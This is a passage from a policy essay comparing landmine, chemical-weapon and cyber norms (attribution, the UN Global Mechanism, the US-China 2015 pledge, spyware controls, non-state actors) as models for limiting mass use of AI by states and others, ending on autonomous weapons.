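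Stigma still influences what the governments that left the treaty say, and possibly what they do. Finland says it remains committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims. Tusk's 48-hour target implies that Poland will keep most of its mines in depots, where they cannot injure farmers, until an attack seems likely. If the five governments lay no mines before a war, the ban will still have prevented most of the peacetime harm, although no law now requires them to wait. Ukraine's official reports deny that the country produces antipersonnel mines, while volunteers advertise theirs on social media. The denials show that the weapon is still embarrassing, but embarrassment has done little to restrain an army fighting for its country's survival.

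Destroying stocks has had a more dependable effect than shame. Volunteers with printers can make thousands of mines, but an army that wants millions needs factories, explosives and time. Finland and Poland have to rebuild that capacity in public, which gives other governments a chance to object or to offer them another means of defence. A similar agreement on AI would have to restrict the data centres and chips needed for mass deployment, which also take a long time to replace. Deleting models would not create the same delay, because a government could restore a copy within hours.

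## Attribution: norms on state cyber operations

Any rule on state hacking depends on attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an act, because hackers hide. Soldiers attacked with gas can usually guess who sent it, but a hospital whose computers are attacked may wait months to find out who did it. Governments also can't get rid of hacking tools by destroying stockpiles, as they can with mines, because a program can be copied in seconds and stored on a laptop. These tools work as well for a criminal gang as for a spy agency, which makes hacking the closest existing parallel to AI models that anyone can download.

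### Eleven voluntary norms

The main rules date from June 2015, when experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists them and describes them as voluntary and non-binding. That December, the General Assembly called by consensus on all states to be guided by them. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, considers the experts' talks the most influential multilateral discussions of how states use information technology.

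Three of the norms ask states to hold back:

- A state should not conduct or knowingly support hacking that breaks its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public.
- A state should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with attacks, or use its own teams to attack others.
- A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts online.

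Under the other eight norms, states should work together on stability, help each other prosecute criminals and terrorists, and answer requests for help from a state under attack. They should also respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, keep supply chains sound while trying to prevent the spread of malicious tools, and encourage people to report software flaws. After an incident, they should weigh all the relevant facts, including how hard attribution is.

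The infrastructure norm covers only acts that already break international law. Diplomats often summarise it as a ban on attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime, though the text doesn't mention peacetime. The summary is roughly right, because damaging another country's grid outside a war would nearly always be illegal, while in a war an army may still hack a power station that is a lawful military target. But the norm does not prohibit breaking into the grid's computers and waiting there, and none of the eleven norms mentions espionage. The norms also don't specify any quantity, so shutting down one hospital and shutting down a thousand both break the infrastructure norm.

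The experts agreed that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government, and that accusations should be substantiated. They did not agree on who should substantiate them or to what standard.

### A permanent forum

A follow-up group failed to agree on a report in 2017, and the General Assembly then ran two parallel sets of talks, one sponsored by Russia and the other by the United States. Both reached consensus in 2021. A second working group open to all states ended on 11 July 2025 with a consensus report. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes how this report created the first permanent UN body on the subject, commonly called the Global Mechanism.

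The Mechanism has spent most of 2026 organising itself. At the first session in March, Iran and Russia asked for changes to the agenda, and the session ended without agreement on it, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Delegates adopted the agenda in July, at the first full plenary in New York. Two smaller groups, one on specific threats and one on helping poorer countries build up their defences, are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December.

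States still disagree about the purpose of the UN Global Mechanism. The European Union wants to carry out the existing norms, and it raised practical subjects including ransomware and the security effects of AI, according to EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026). Russia used the July session to press for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from NAMIB, a Russian association. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* notes that the consensus rule gives every state a veto over either plan. States also blocked 50 of the 92 companies, research groups and charities that applied to take part. One state's objection is enough to exclude an applicant, and the state need not give a reason, according to UNODA, the UN's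 disarmament office.

The Mechanism can't investigate an attack or name an attacker, and because it decides by consensus, the accused state could block any finding anyway. Its most useful product may be a modest one, a directory of officials whom governments can call in a crisis. EU Cyber Direct expects progress on it. Such a call might prevent a misreading like the one in 1940, when Britain took a German navigational error for a change in policy.

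### The US–China promise of 2015

Outsiders have rarely been able to measure whether a limit on state hacking worked. The best data concern a pledge that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made on 25 September 2015. They promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for economic advantage, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The pledge did not restrict spying on each other's governments and armies.

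The data come from *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. FireEye followed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and May 2016 it found 262 successful intrusions by these groups, 182 of them into networks in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 intrusions for April 2014 and fewer than five for May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) puts the fall at 90% in two years and reports that security executives and government advisers thought Beijing was keeping its promise.

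The decline in FireEye's chart began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, which suggests the promise deserves less credit for it. The numbers dropped further shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment. The monthly figures are also too high to count only new intrusions, since 262 over 40 months would average fewer than seven a month. They include every intrusion still under way, so some of the fall could be due to victims finding and removing intruders sooner.

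FireEye offered three explanations. First, Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and stopping officers from using state resources for their own purposes. Second, public reports had exposed Chinese operations, including FireEye's own account in February 2013 of an army unit that had stolen company secrets for years. Third, the American government had started to act against the hacking. It charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and a week before Xi's visit Obama spoke publicly of measures that would put "significant strains" on relations. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing is curbing industrial spying on the West* gives more weight to Xi's push for control, noting that some of the groups stealing from American companies were also stealing from Chinese ones.

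These explanations are hard to separate because they overlap in time. The fall began before the promise, so the promise cannot have caused most of it, though it may have helped keep the numbers low for a while. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups still broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

The low numbers did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to break into firms that manage other companies' computers, and through them into clients in at least a dozen countries. Britain and other allies blamed the ministry at the same time. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on China, partly over the theft of technology, so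 the threat that had helped produce the promise was much weaker.

Even perfect evidence of a theft might not have shown a breach, because the promise's wording, like that of the ban on blinding lasers, made a breach depend on a purpose that outsiders could hardly observe. In 2015 and 2016, for example, one group collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. The software could help an army, a spy agency or a competitor, and FireEye acknowledged that it could not tell which the data was meant for without seeing where it went.

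### Why large campaigns are easier to trace

Investigators almost never find one decisive clue. FireEye described slowly accumulating four kinds of evidence. The size and skill of an operation indicate who had the resources for it. Distinctive tools and habits can link separate break-ins. Mistakes such as a language setting left in the code, or working hours that fit one time zone, point to a place. The choice of victims suggests a motive. A careful attacker can fake some of this evidence, but faking all of it for years is difficult.

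Scale helps investigators because each operation is another chance for the attackers to make a mistake. If each break-in has a 2% chance of leaving a clue that identifies the group, ten break-ins give about an 18% chance of at least one such clue, and 200 give 98%. One clue can also expose the group's earlier operations. FireEye often discovered that two sets of intrusions it had tracked separately belonged to the same people.

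AI may weaken some of this evidence. If hundreds of groups use the same downloaded model to write their tools, the tools will contain fewer clues about who made them. But running the model against thousands of targets for months requires rented or owned data centres, which leave bills, contracts and logs. AI could therefore make a single attack harder to trace but a large, sustained campaign easier, at least where the data centre's owner cooperates.

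Even with good evidence, investigators may still not know how far a government directed the hackers. FireEye's 72 groups seemed to include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, who sometimes shared the state's interests. The norm against states knowingly tolerating attacks from their territory is meant for such cases, but proving that a government knew about an attack is often no easier than proving that it gave the order.

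### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two attacks in 2017 spread uncontrolled. The first, WannaCry, began on 12 May, locking computers and demanding ransom. It copied itself between machines through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, using a tool that the NSA had developed and unknown people had published in April. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, largely stopped it by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading.

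NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it used the same leaked tool along with stolen passwords. It looked like ransomware, but paying didn't bring the data back. It spread from Ukraine to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many others. American officials put the damage at $10 billion.

A limit on copies or computing power would not have prevented either of these attacks, because each did enormous harm after a single release and needed no data centre. A self-spreading program, like an engineered pathogen, has to be stopped before its first release. A ban on releasing such programs would be simpler than any numerical limit, and every infected machine would be evidence of a breach.

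The spread also helped investigators, because samples were easy to get. Within three days, a Google researcher pointed out that an early version of WannaCry shared code with earlier malware by North Korean hackers. Ukraine's security service accused Russia over NotPetya within a week. But the American and British governments took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry and almost eight to blame the Russian military for NotPetya. They probably spent most of that time confirming the evidence and deciding whether to accuse a state publicly, since an accusation raises the question of how to respond.

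### Spying, or preparing for sabotage

Spies avoid the kind of attention that WannaCry attracted. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service put a back door into an update of SolarWinds' network management software. Up to 18,000 organisations installed it, but the hackers went further into only about 100 companies and nine American federal agencies. They in effect limited their own scale, because each extra victim might have noticed them. FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the operation that December.

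Governments tolerate much cyber espionage because they do it themselves. After hackers took the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office in 2015, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American spying had already made it harder for Washington to complain.

The Chinese group Volt Typhoon shows why this tolerance is risky. Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies exposed it in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies announced that it had been inside some networks for at least five years, including those of water, energy and transport companies. The hackers mostly used administrative tools already installed on their victims' machines, so they left little distinctive code. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to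 disrupt these services in a crisis, mainly because water companies hold little information worth stealing. China denies involvement.

Access for spying looks the same as access for sabotage until the intruder uses it. A victim that finds an intruder in a power company's network may therefore know who it is and still not know whether a norm is at risk. In the repeated game used to describe restraint in gas warfare, q is the detection term. For cyber operations, q is the chance of noticing an intrusion multiplied by the chance of identifying the intruder in time to reply. A state that notices half of all intrusions and identifies the intruder in time in half of those cases has a q of only 25%, the minimum in the basic example.

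The costs of being named have been small.

| Operation | Who was blamed, and when | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | North Korea, December 2017 | American and EU sanctions on a front company; American charges against three programmers |
| NotPetya | Russian military, February 2018 | American and EU sanctions; American charges against six officers in 2020 |
| SolarWinds | Russian foreign intelligence, April 2021 | American sanctions; ten Russian diplomats expelled |
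| Volt Typhoon | China, May 2023 | The FBI cleared the group's software from hundreds of hijacked routers |
| Salt Typhoon, which entered American telephone companies | China, November 2024 | American sanctions on a company in Sichuan, January 2025 |

North Korea was already under such heavy sanctions that adding one more company probably made little difference. Criminal charges keep the accused from travelling to countries that might arrest them, but their governments will not hand them over. Blaming Russia for NotPetya also gave insurers a ground for refusing to pay Merck, one of the victims. They argued that the attack was an act of war, and Merck had to win its case in court.

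### Do the norms restrain anyone?

States have done much less damage by hacking than they probably could. Supporters of the norms can cite this as evidence that the norms work, but there are two simpler explanations.

Sabotage by hacking is often not worth it for a state. An intruder who switches off a power station gives up access that may have taken years to obtain, and engineers can often restore the supply within hours. When Russian military hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, it was restored the same day. Since 2022 Russia has mostly relied on missiles and drones to wreck Ukraine's power stations. Secrets stay valuable for longer, so a government with good access to a foreign network will often prefer to keep spying.

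The other explanation is deterrence. The December 2015 blackout in Ukraine came six months after a Russian expert had agreed to the infrastructure norm at the UN. A second blackout hit Kyiv a year later. In those years Russian hackers also got into the networks of American energy companies, according to the US government, but did not turn anything off. The same norm covered both countries, but Moscow could expect a stronger reply from the United States. Japan's use of gas in China, but not against American troops, fits the same pattern. The United States also appears to think in terms of deterrence. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning.

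This comparison is the best evidence available, and it favours deterrence. But Russia was fighting Ukraine and not the United States, so it had more reason to attack Ukraine anyway. Norms may also restrain some states without anyone noticing, since nobody can count the attacks that a government decided against. The norms clearly give accusers a common standard, which helps allies act together. However, the White House's statement on NotPetya called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and did not mention the norms.

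If deterrence is the main restraint on state cyber operations, the countries least able to retaliate get the least protection. Better attribution would help them only if others were willing to punish the attacker on their behalf, and judging by the table, the punishment would be light.

### Firms that sell hacking tools

Many governments don't develop their own hacking tools. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) identified 435 entities in 42 countries connected to the trade in spyware, software that secretly reads a phone's messages and can often switch on its microphone. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that the commercial hacking industry doubles every ten years and that spyware targets thousands of people a year, according to ITPro's *UK leads international efforts to tackle 'hackers for hire'*. Freedom House had identified 48 governments that pursued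 exiles and refugees abroad, and at least 19 of them used spyware, according to its *How Pall Mall Process can help combat commercial spyware abuse*.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to govern this market. Its members do not try to ban the tools, which police also use against serious crime. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) asks governments to license exports only to a specific user for a defined lawful purpose, exclude irresponsible sellers from public contracts, have an independent body review their own use, and impose penalties such as travel bans on people who profit from abuse. The code is voluntary, and more than 27 countries support it. It combines access control, through export licences, with a rule that limits use by purpose, much like the Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion.

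Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026, and the United States signed on. The guidelines recommend checks on customers, technical controls on access and continuous monitoring of who can use a tool (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Civil society groups had asked for more, including a compulsory "kill switch" that would let a seller cut off an abusive customer. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, said there is no clear way to track what countries are doing under either document.

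Abuse has continued in the meantime. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found that someone had used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, in 2026 to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. The researchers could identify the product with high confidence, which is common in this field because a hacked phone contains the maker's code but not the customer's name.

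Firms are easier to punish than states. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users, and in 2025 an American court ordered NSO to pay damages and stop targeting the service. NSO could not ignore the ruling the way Russia ignores indictments, because it has investors, needs suppliers and wants American customers.

A seller may also know how widely its customers use a tool. An NSO price list that became public in 2016 charged $650,000 to watch ten iPhones, on top of a $500,000 set-up fee, so the price depended on the number of targets. A government could require companies to declare the number of targets they sell, as chemical plants declare tonnes, and to refuse orders above a limit. How much NSO can see of its customers' work is in dispute. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that Tusk made the allegation on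 3 December, as prosecutors charged nine people over Poland's past use of Pegasus. NSO has long denied having such access.

At $65,000 a phone, the price of spyware alone kept most customers from watching many people. The states behind the Pall Mall code expect AI to make intrusion tools more available and harder to monitor. If a government can do the same work with a downloaded model, it won't need a seller, and no one outside that government will track how many phones it targets.

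## Whether small users' violations undo large users' restraint

A gang can download the same model a government uses and run it just as secretly, and no agreement will stop every gang. A limit on mass use is therefore practical only if states and large firms keep to it even while small actors keep breaking the law.

On the contagion view, small users' violations do undo large users' restraint. Each unpunished attack makes the practice look more normal, until some government justifies its own attacks by saying that everyone is doing it. On the separation view, governments treat attacks by criminals as crimes and judge one another only by what governments do, so their restraint survives as long as no state sponsors the criminals. Similarly, murder happens in every country, but nobody concludes from this that armies may shoot prisoners.

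The repeated game used earlier for gas warfare shows how small attacks could break restraint even if nobody's morals change. With the basic payoffs, restraint between two states holds if:

q ≥ 0.25 + 2e

Here q is the chance that a state detects its rival's breach when it happens, and e is the chance in each round that it wrongly blames a rival that held back. If attacks by unknown gangs push e up to 20%, q must be at least 65% for restraint to hold, and if e is above 37.5%, even certain detection is not enough. Small attacks raise e only when somebody mistakes them for a state's, so a thousand attacks that are obviously the work of criminals do less damage to restraint than a few ambiguous ones. A state that acts through a gang also weakens restraint, but by lowering q.

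### Gas attacks by groups and by governments

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, trained chemists and a factory that it hoped would make sarin by the tonne, but the factory never worked as planned. In June 1994 members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, and in March 1995 five of them pierced plastic bags of it with umbrella tips on Tokyo subway trains. The two attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

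No government took up poison gas in response to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but had no law against making sarin when police found traces of it near the cult's compound in 1994. Parliament passed one within weeks of the attack, and Japan ratified the Convention in September 1995. American supporters of the treaty cited the attack in the 1997 Senate debate. The best-known violation by a small actor therefore probably strengthened the rule against chemical weapons.

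Frequent minor attacks might still weaken a rule in a way that one atrocity does not. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database covers attacks by groups other than governments. *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks* (DeLuca, Chai and colleagues) found 383 chemical attacks in it between 1970 and 2017, about 0.2% of all the attacks recorded. In the 154 cases with an identified chemical, the most common were chlorine (26%) and tear gas (21%). Chemical attacks averaged six a year until 2011 and almost 25 a year afterwards.

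That rise coincided with the war in Syria, where the government was also using gas. If there was contagion, it may have spread from the state to the groups. But the timing is weak evidence of contagion, because the Islamic State had its own reasons to use gas and had captured territory with laboratories and industrial chemicals.

*Nowhere to Hide*, a 2019 study by the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, found credible evidence of 336 chemical attacks in Syria and attributed about 98% of them to the government and the rest to the Islamic State. A rule that restrained only the government would have prevented roughly 329 of them. The study may have missed some Islamic State attacks, since the consultancy IHS counted at least 52 by the group in Syria and Iraq up to late 2016. Even if all 52 had happened in Syria, the government's share would be 86%.

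The difference in deaths is also large. Estimates of the number killed in the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 range from a few hundred to 1,429, the American government's figure. United Nations inspectors calculated that one type of rocket used there could hold about 56 litres of agent, roughly ten times what Aum took onto the subway.

Small users did make it easier for the Syrian government to blame rebels for chemical attacks, since a cult had already produced sarin. In March 2013 the government asked the United Nations to investigate an alleged rebel gas attack near Aleppo. After the Damascus attack, Vladimir Putin wrote in the New York Times that there was "every reason to believe" the rebels were responsible. But such denials became harder to believe as the evidence came in. The joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW concluded that the sarin used in the 2017 attack on Khan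 Shaykhun had most likely been made with a precursor from Syria's own original stockpile.

### Mines laid by armed groups

Landmines are a harder test because small actors often use them. In its 2025 report, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines said that non-state armed groups had laid anti-personnel mines in 13 countries. The 2026 report lists the same 13 countries, according to ABC News. If contagion were strong, the governments of those countries should be among the most likely to lay mines themselves.

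| Countries | Armed groups laid mines | Government forces laid mines |
|---|---|---|
| Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Central African Republic, Colombia, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Togo (treaty members) | Yes | Not reported |
| India, Pakistan (non-members) | Yes | Not reported |
| Myanmar (non-member) | Yes | Yes |
| Iran, North Korea, Russia (non-members) | Not reported | Yes |
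| Ukraine (member) | Not reported | Yes |

Of the 13 governments, only Myanmar's also laid mines, and its army was already doing so when the campaign began reporting in 1999. None of the ten treaty members has left. The five countries that did leave cited Russia and Belarus, which have large armies. On this evidence, mass use by a powerful neighbour weakens restraint far more than small-scale use at home.

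Reports on the nine African members are few and independent researchers can hardly get there, so the International Campaign to Ban Landmines treats the nine as one group and may have missed some use by soldiers. These governments may also have little need for mines against small bands that move among villages, and several rely on aid from countries that support the ban, so they give up less by not using mines than Finland would.

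In 2024 improvised mines killed or injured 2,077 people, and factory-made anti-personnel mines killed or injured 1,540. If armies had caused no casualties with factory-made mines, 57% of these casualties would have remained. That share is only a rough guide to who laid the mines, because armies also use improvised mines and armed groups also lay factory-made mines that they capture. Ukrainian forces, for example, use a 3D-printed type that they drop from drones, and one seller advertised metal-cased improvised mines at 100 hryvnia (about $2.50) each for orders of a thousand.

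Comparing how much harm each group causes today also understates what a working rule achieves. Factory-made mines cause fewer casualties than improvised ones partly because most of the world's armies have given them up. The ban's effect depends on what those armies would do without it, and Russia's minefields in Ukraine give some idea of that.

#### Commitments by the groups themselves

Armed groups cannot sign the Mine Ban Treaty because only states can, so members of the landmine campaign founded Geneva Call in 2000. The organisation asks armed groups to sign a "Deed of Commitment" to a total ban, and the government of the canton of Geneva keeps the signed deeds, according to ICRC's *Puntland State of Somalia Adhering to a Total Ban on Anti-Personnel Mines*.

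Geneva Call's *Official DoC Banning anti personnel mines* (2023) states that signing does not affect a group's legal status, so a government need not fear that a promise about mines will turn rebels into a recognised state. Signatories agree to encourage other groups to sign. They also accept that Geneva Call may publicise whether they comply, so a group that breaks its promise risks public exposure.

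Geneva Call reports that 49 armed movements have signed its mine deed and mostly kept to it, and it credits the deed with the destruction of tens of thousands of stockpiled mines. According to Geneva Call, the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, destroyed 20,493 of these, including its last 2,485 by January 2019.

Bongard and Somer (2011), in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*, concluded from this experience that such deeds can improve compliance with at least some norms. That seems right, but groups choose whether to sign, and a movement that hopes to govern a country has more to gain from a good reputation than a group that wants to terrorise one. So the deeds probably work best on the groups that most resemble states.

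Some armed groups are large. Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) estimates that 204 million people live in areas that armed groups fully or partly control. The Houthis, who hold Yemen's capital, have laid mines in quantities more typical of an army. A scale limit has to apply to such groups according to their size, whatever their legal status.

Geneva Call dealt with 186 groups in 2025 and obtained 15 new written commitments on subjects such as hunger, aid delivery and the environment. It also complained that states were eroding respect for the laws of war, at times in contrast to some armed groups. Geneva Call has an interest in presenting armed groups as open to persuasion, but its complaint fits the pattern in Syria and eastern Europe, where it was governments that damaged the norm.

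### Criminals with AI agents

The record of AI-aided hacking covers only a few months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that such attacks had increased markedly since September, as CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency saw no new techniques, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. It thought ordinary good security would stop nearly all of them.

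Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52. Officials and experts suspect AI in many of the cases, but a count of reports can't show how many involved it, and one flaw in popular software can produce hundreds of breaches at once. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

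The British and Japanese agencies have responded as they would to crime, by collecting reports and telling organisations to improve their defences. The separation view predicts this response, but a few months is too short to test that view. Ransomware provides a longer record. Gangs have locked up the computers of hospitals and city governments for about a decade, and in that time all UN members endorsed the norms on state hacking twice, in 2021 and 2025. Crime therefore did not stop governments from agreeing on the norms. Their agreement is little evidence of whether they followed them, since deterrence seems to explain most of their restraint.

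The larger the share of harm that small actors cause, the smaller the share that a limit on large users can prevent, and in hacking the small actors' share is probably rising. But the gangs' campaigns are a poor measure of what a government could do with 100,000 chips. A gang looks for victims who will pay and moves on when an attack fails, while a state could keep trying the same power companies for years and then use all the access it had gained on the same day.

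The FBI's warning concerns the most dangerous kind of target, because both gangs and states break into power and water companies, and a government might blame the wrong party for an intrusion there. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay for a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts, raises the possibility that a group could attack one of the two countries and make the attack appear to come from the other. Chan proposes an emergency line on which the two governments could establish who was responsible before either replied, which in the game reduces e. The line works only if each side believes the other's denial, which is easier if they have already exchanged information in less serious cases, about people who tried to misuse AI models. Chan suggests that exchange too, and notes that the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree against terrorism, cybercrime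 and drugs.

### What still works against small actors

Criminal law is the basic tool for restraining small users. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to groups and individuals. The resolution is useful because it makes policing small actors a duty that states owe one another. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) want governments to declare that this duty extends to AI models that could help such people. But states find it easier to accept a duty to legislate than to carry it out. More than 50 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have not passed adequate laws to enforce it. Even a good law does little against a hacker who lives abroad.

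Pan and Cheng think that downloadable models have made it impossible to detect misuse or enforce safeguards, so they propose a tax on developers, similar to a pollution tax. The amount would depend on how much a model could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Developers could reduce it by adding safeguards, limiting access or building tools that help inspectors, and the revenue would pay for extra monitoring. Pan and Cheng admit that nobody can yet measure these risks precisely. The tax would also have to apply in the countries where the leading open-weight developers work. It would do nothing about models already published, but it might make a company hesitate before releasing the next one, which a criminal law aimed at users cannot do.

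Shared safety rules have a similar limit. Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common guardrails, so that attackers can't choose the country whose models refuse least. That would help with models people use through a company's service, but not with open-weight ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so for the moment an agreement about which model weights Chinese companies publish would matter more than one about what their chatbots answer.

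Defence is the most promising tool against small actors, provided that organisations use the adaptation buffer. The British agency's claim that good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen is encouraging, but it also implies that many victims lacked good practice. A scale limit makes defence more manageable, because a hospital can reasonably prepare for an attack by a gang but hardly for one by a foreign government with a data centre.

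Governments can also control whatever small actors need in bulk. Since 2021, members of the public in the European Union have needed a licence to buy hydrogen peroxide stronger than 12%, because bombers make explosives from it, and sellers must report suspicious purchases. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010 because insurgents were turning it into roadside bombs. Many bomb-makers switched to potassium chlorate, a chemical used in matches, so the ban raised their costs without stopping them. Such controls work best when the material has few substitutes.

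Hacking at large scale requires a lot of computing power and access to models. A gang that runs thousands of agents has to rent machines, hijack them or buy stolen accounts. Cloud companies can ask who their customers are and look into sudden heavy use, and AI companies can close the accounts that resellers offer. These measures don't restrict what a person can do with eight chips in a basement, but they make it harder for that person to become a large user, which is all that a limit on scale needs to do.

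### States that hide behind small actors

The separation view holds only if states do not sponsor the small actors, and they often do. Sometimes a government creates the group. In January 2024 hackers calling themselves the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn made a water tank overflow in the Texas town of Muleshoe. They claimed to be patriotic volunteers, but in December 2025 American prosecutors alleged that Russian military intelligence had founded, paid for and directed the group.

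In other cases a government supplies weapons. Human Rights Watch found that fighters from the Wagner Group, a Russian military company, laid mines and booby traps around Tripoli in 2019 and 2020. Neither Russia nor Libya belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, but using a private company still let Moscow avoid responsibility for the mines.

States most often help hacking gangs by tolerating them, which is also the hardest kind of help to prove. In May 2021 a gang that American officials believed was based in Russia shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the gang. The next month he gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits to attacks. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested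 14 suspected members of another gang, REvil, at Washington's request. The cooperation ended a few weeks later, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia had evidently been able to act against the gangs all along, and did so when it wanted something.

States also imitate small actors, as Russia did when it made NotPetya look like ransomware, and shared AI models could make such disguises easier. Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection as Chan, argues that models, cloud services and skilled people move constantly between governments, companies and individuals, so agreements that bind only states will miss much of what happens.

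International law sets a high bar for holding a government responsible for crimes committed by a group it sponsors. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had acted illegally by arming and training the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that it was not responsible for the rebels' own crimes, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which they were committed. It is much easier to prove that a government supplied a group than that it directed the group's operations. The treaties on mines and chemical weapons make supply itself a violation by forbidding members to transfer the weapons to anyone or to help anyone use them.

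An agreement on AI could do the same with computing power. Banning the supply of the model would be useless, since the group can download it. But a group that keeps 100,000 copies running for months needs data-centre capacity, so unless it has stolen the access, the size of the operation is evidence of a sponsor.

A government could avoid this by dividing the work among many contractors, each below the threshold. A rule equivalent to the Chemical Weapons Convention's national totals would count the computing power that a government provides to contractors, militias and friendly hackers toward its own total. Governments would disagree about whom to include, but they would at least be arguing about payments and machines, which leave records, instead of about who gave an order.

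## Limits on mass use of AI by armies and governments

Mass use can be detected through payments and machines only while it requires them. Until recently, it also required many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, or one for every 180. An army that flies 10,000 piloted attack drones at once needs about 10,000 pilots. AI can already do much of the watching and some of the flying, so the need for staff and pilots, which limited scale without any treaty, is weakening.

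### One person and a million weapons

Once switched on, autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention. In *The Future Role of AI in Warfare*, one of the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that this makes them weapons of mass destruction. Someone has to aim each rifle and fly each ordinary drone, but one person can launch as many autonomous weapons as they can buy and transport. Small ones could be very cheap, since a few grams of explosive can kill someone at close range, and Russell reckons that a million would fit in a shipping container. A single attacker could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb, leave the buildings standing and choose the victims by age, sex or ethnicity.

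Fitting a million weapons into one 40-foot container is a stretch, because the container carries about 27 tonnes, or 27 grams for each weapon. Armies have reconnaissance drones that light, but they fly for less than half an hour and carry little more than a camera. With ten containers each weapon could weigh 270 grams, so the attacker would need nine more lorries, but the argument would still hold. Money is a greater obstacle. At $100 each, a million weapons would cost $100 million, more than almost any criminal or armed group could pay.

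Hardly anyone but a state could make small autonomous weapons in bulk, so a small actor who wanted large numbers of them would have to buy or steal weapons that a state had made. Russell and thousands of other researchers predicted in a 2015 open letter that such weapons would reach terrorists through the black market. Although a limit on large users does nothing about small ones in hacking, limiting how many of these weapons states make would also keep mass quantities away from small actors.

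### Replies from the military side

Paul Scharre, Lamberth's co-author and a former US Army Ranger, responded to an earlier version of the argument, the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*. He thought that governments had little reason to mass-produce weapons for killing civilians, that jammers and even nets could stop small drones, and that terrorists could not build enough of them. The last point is an argument for keeping states' stocks small, since terrorists would have to get large numbers of drones from states. Nets do work, and Ukraine has hung them over roads near the front, but covering a whole city would be much harder.

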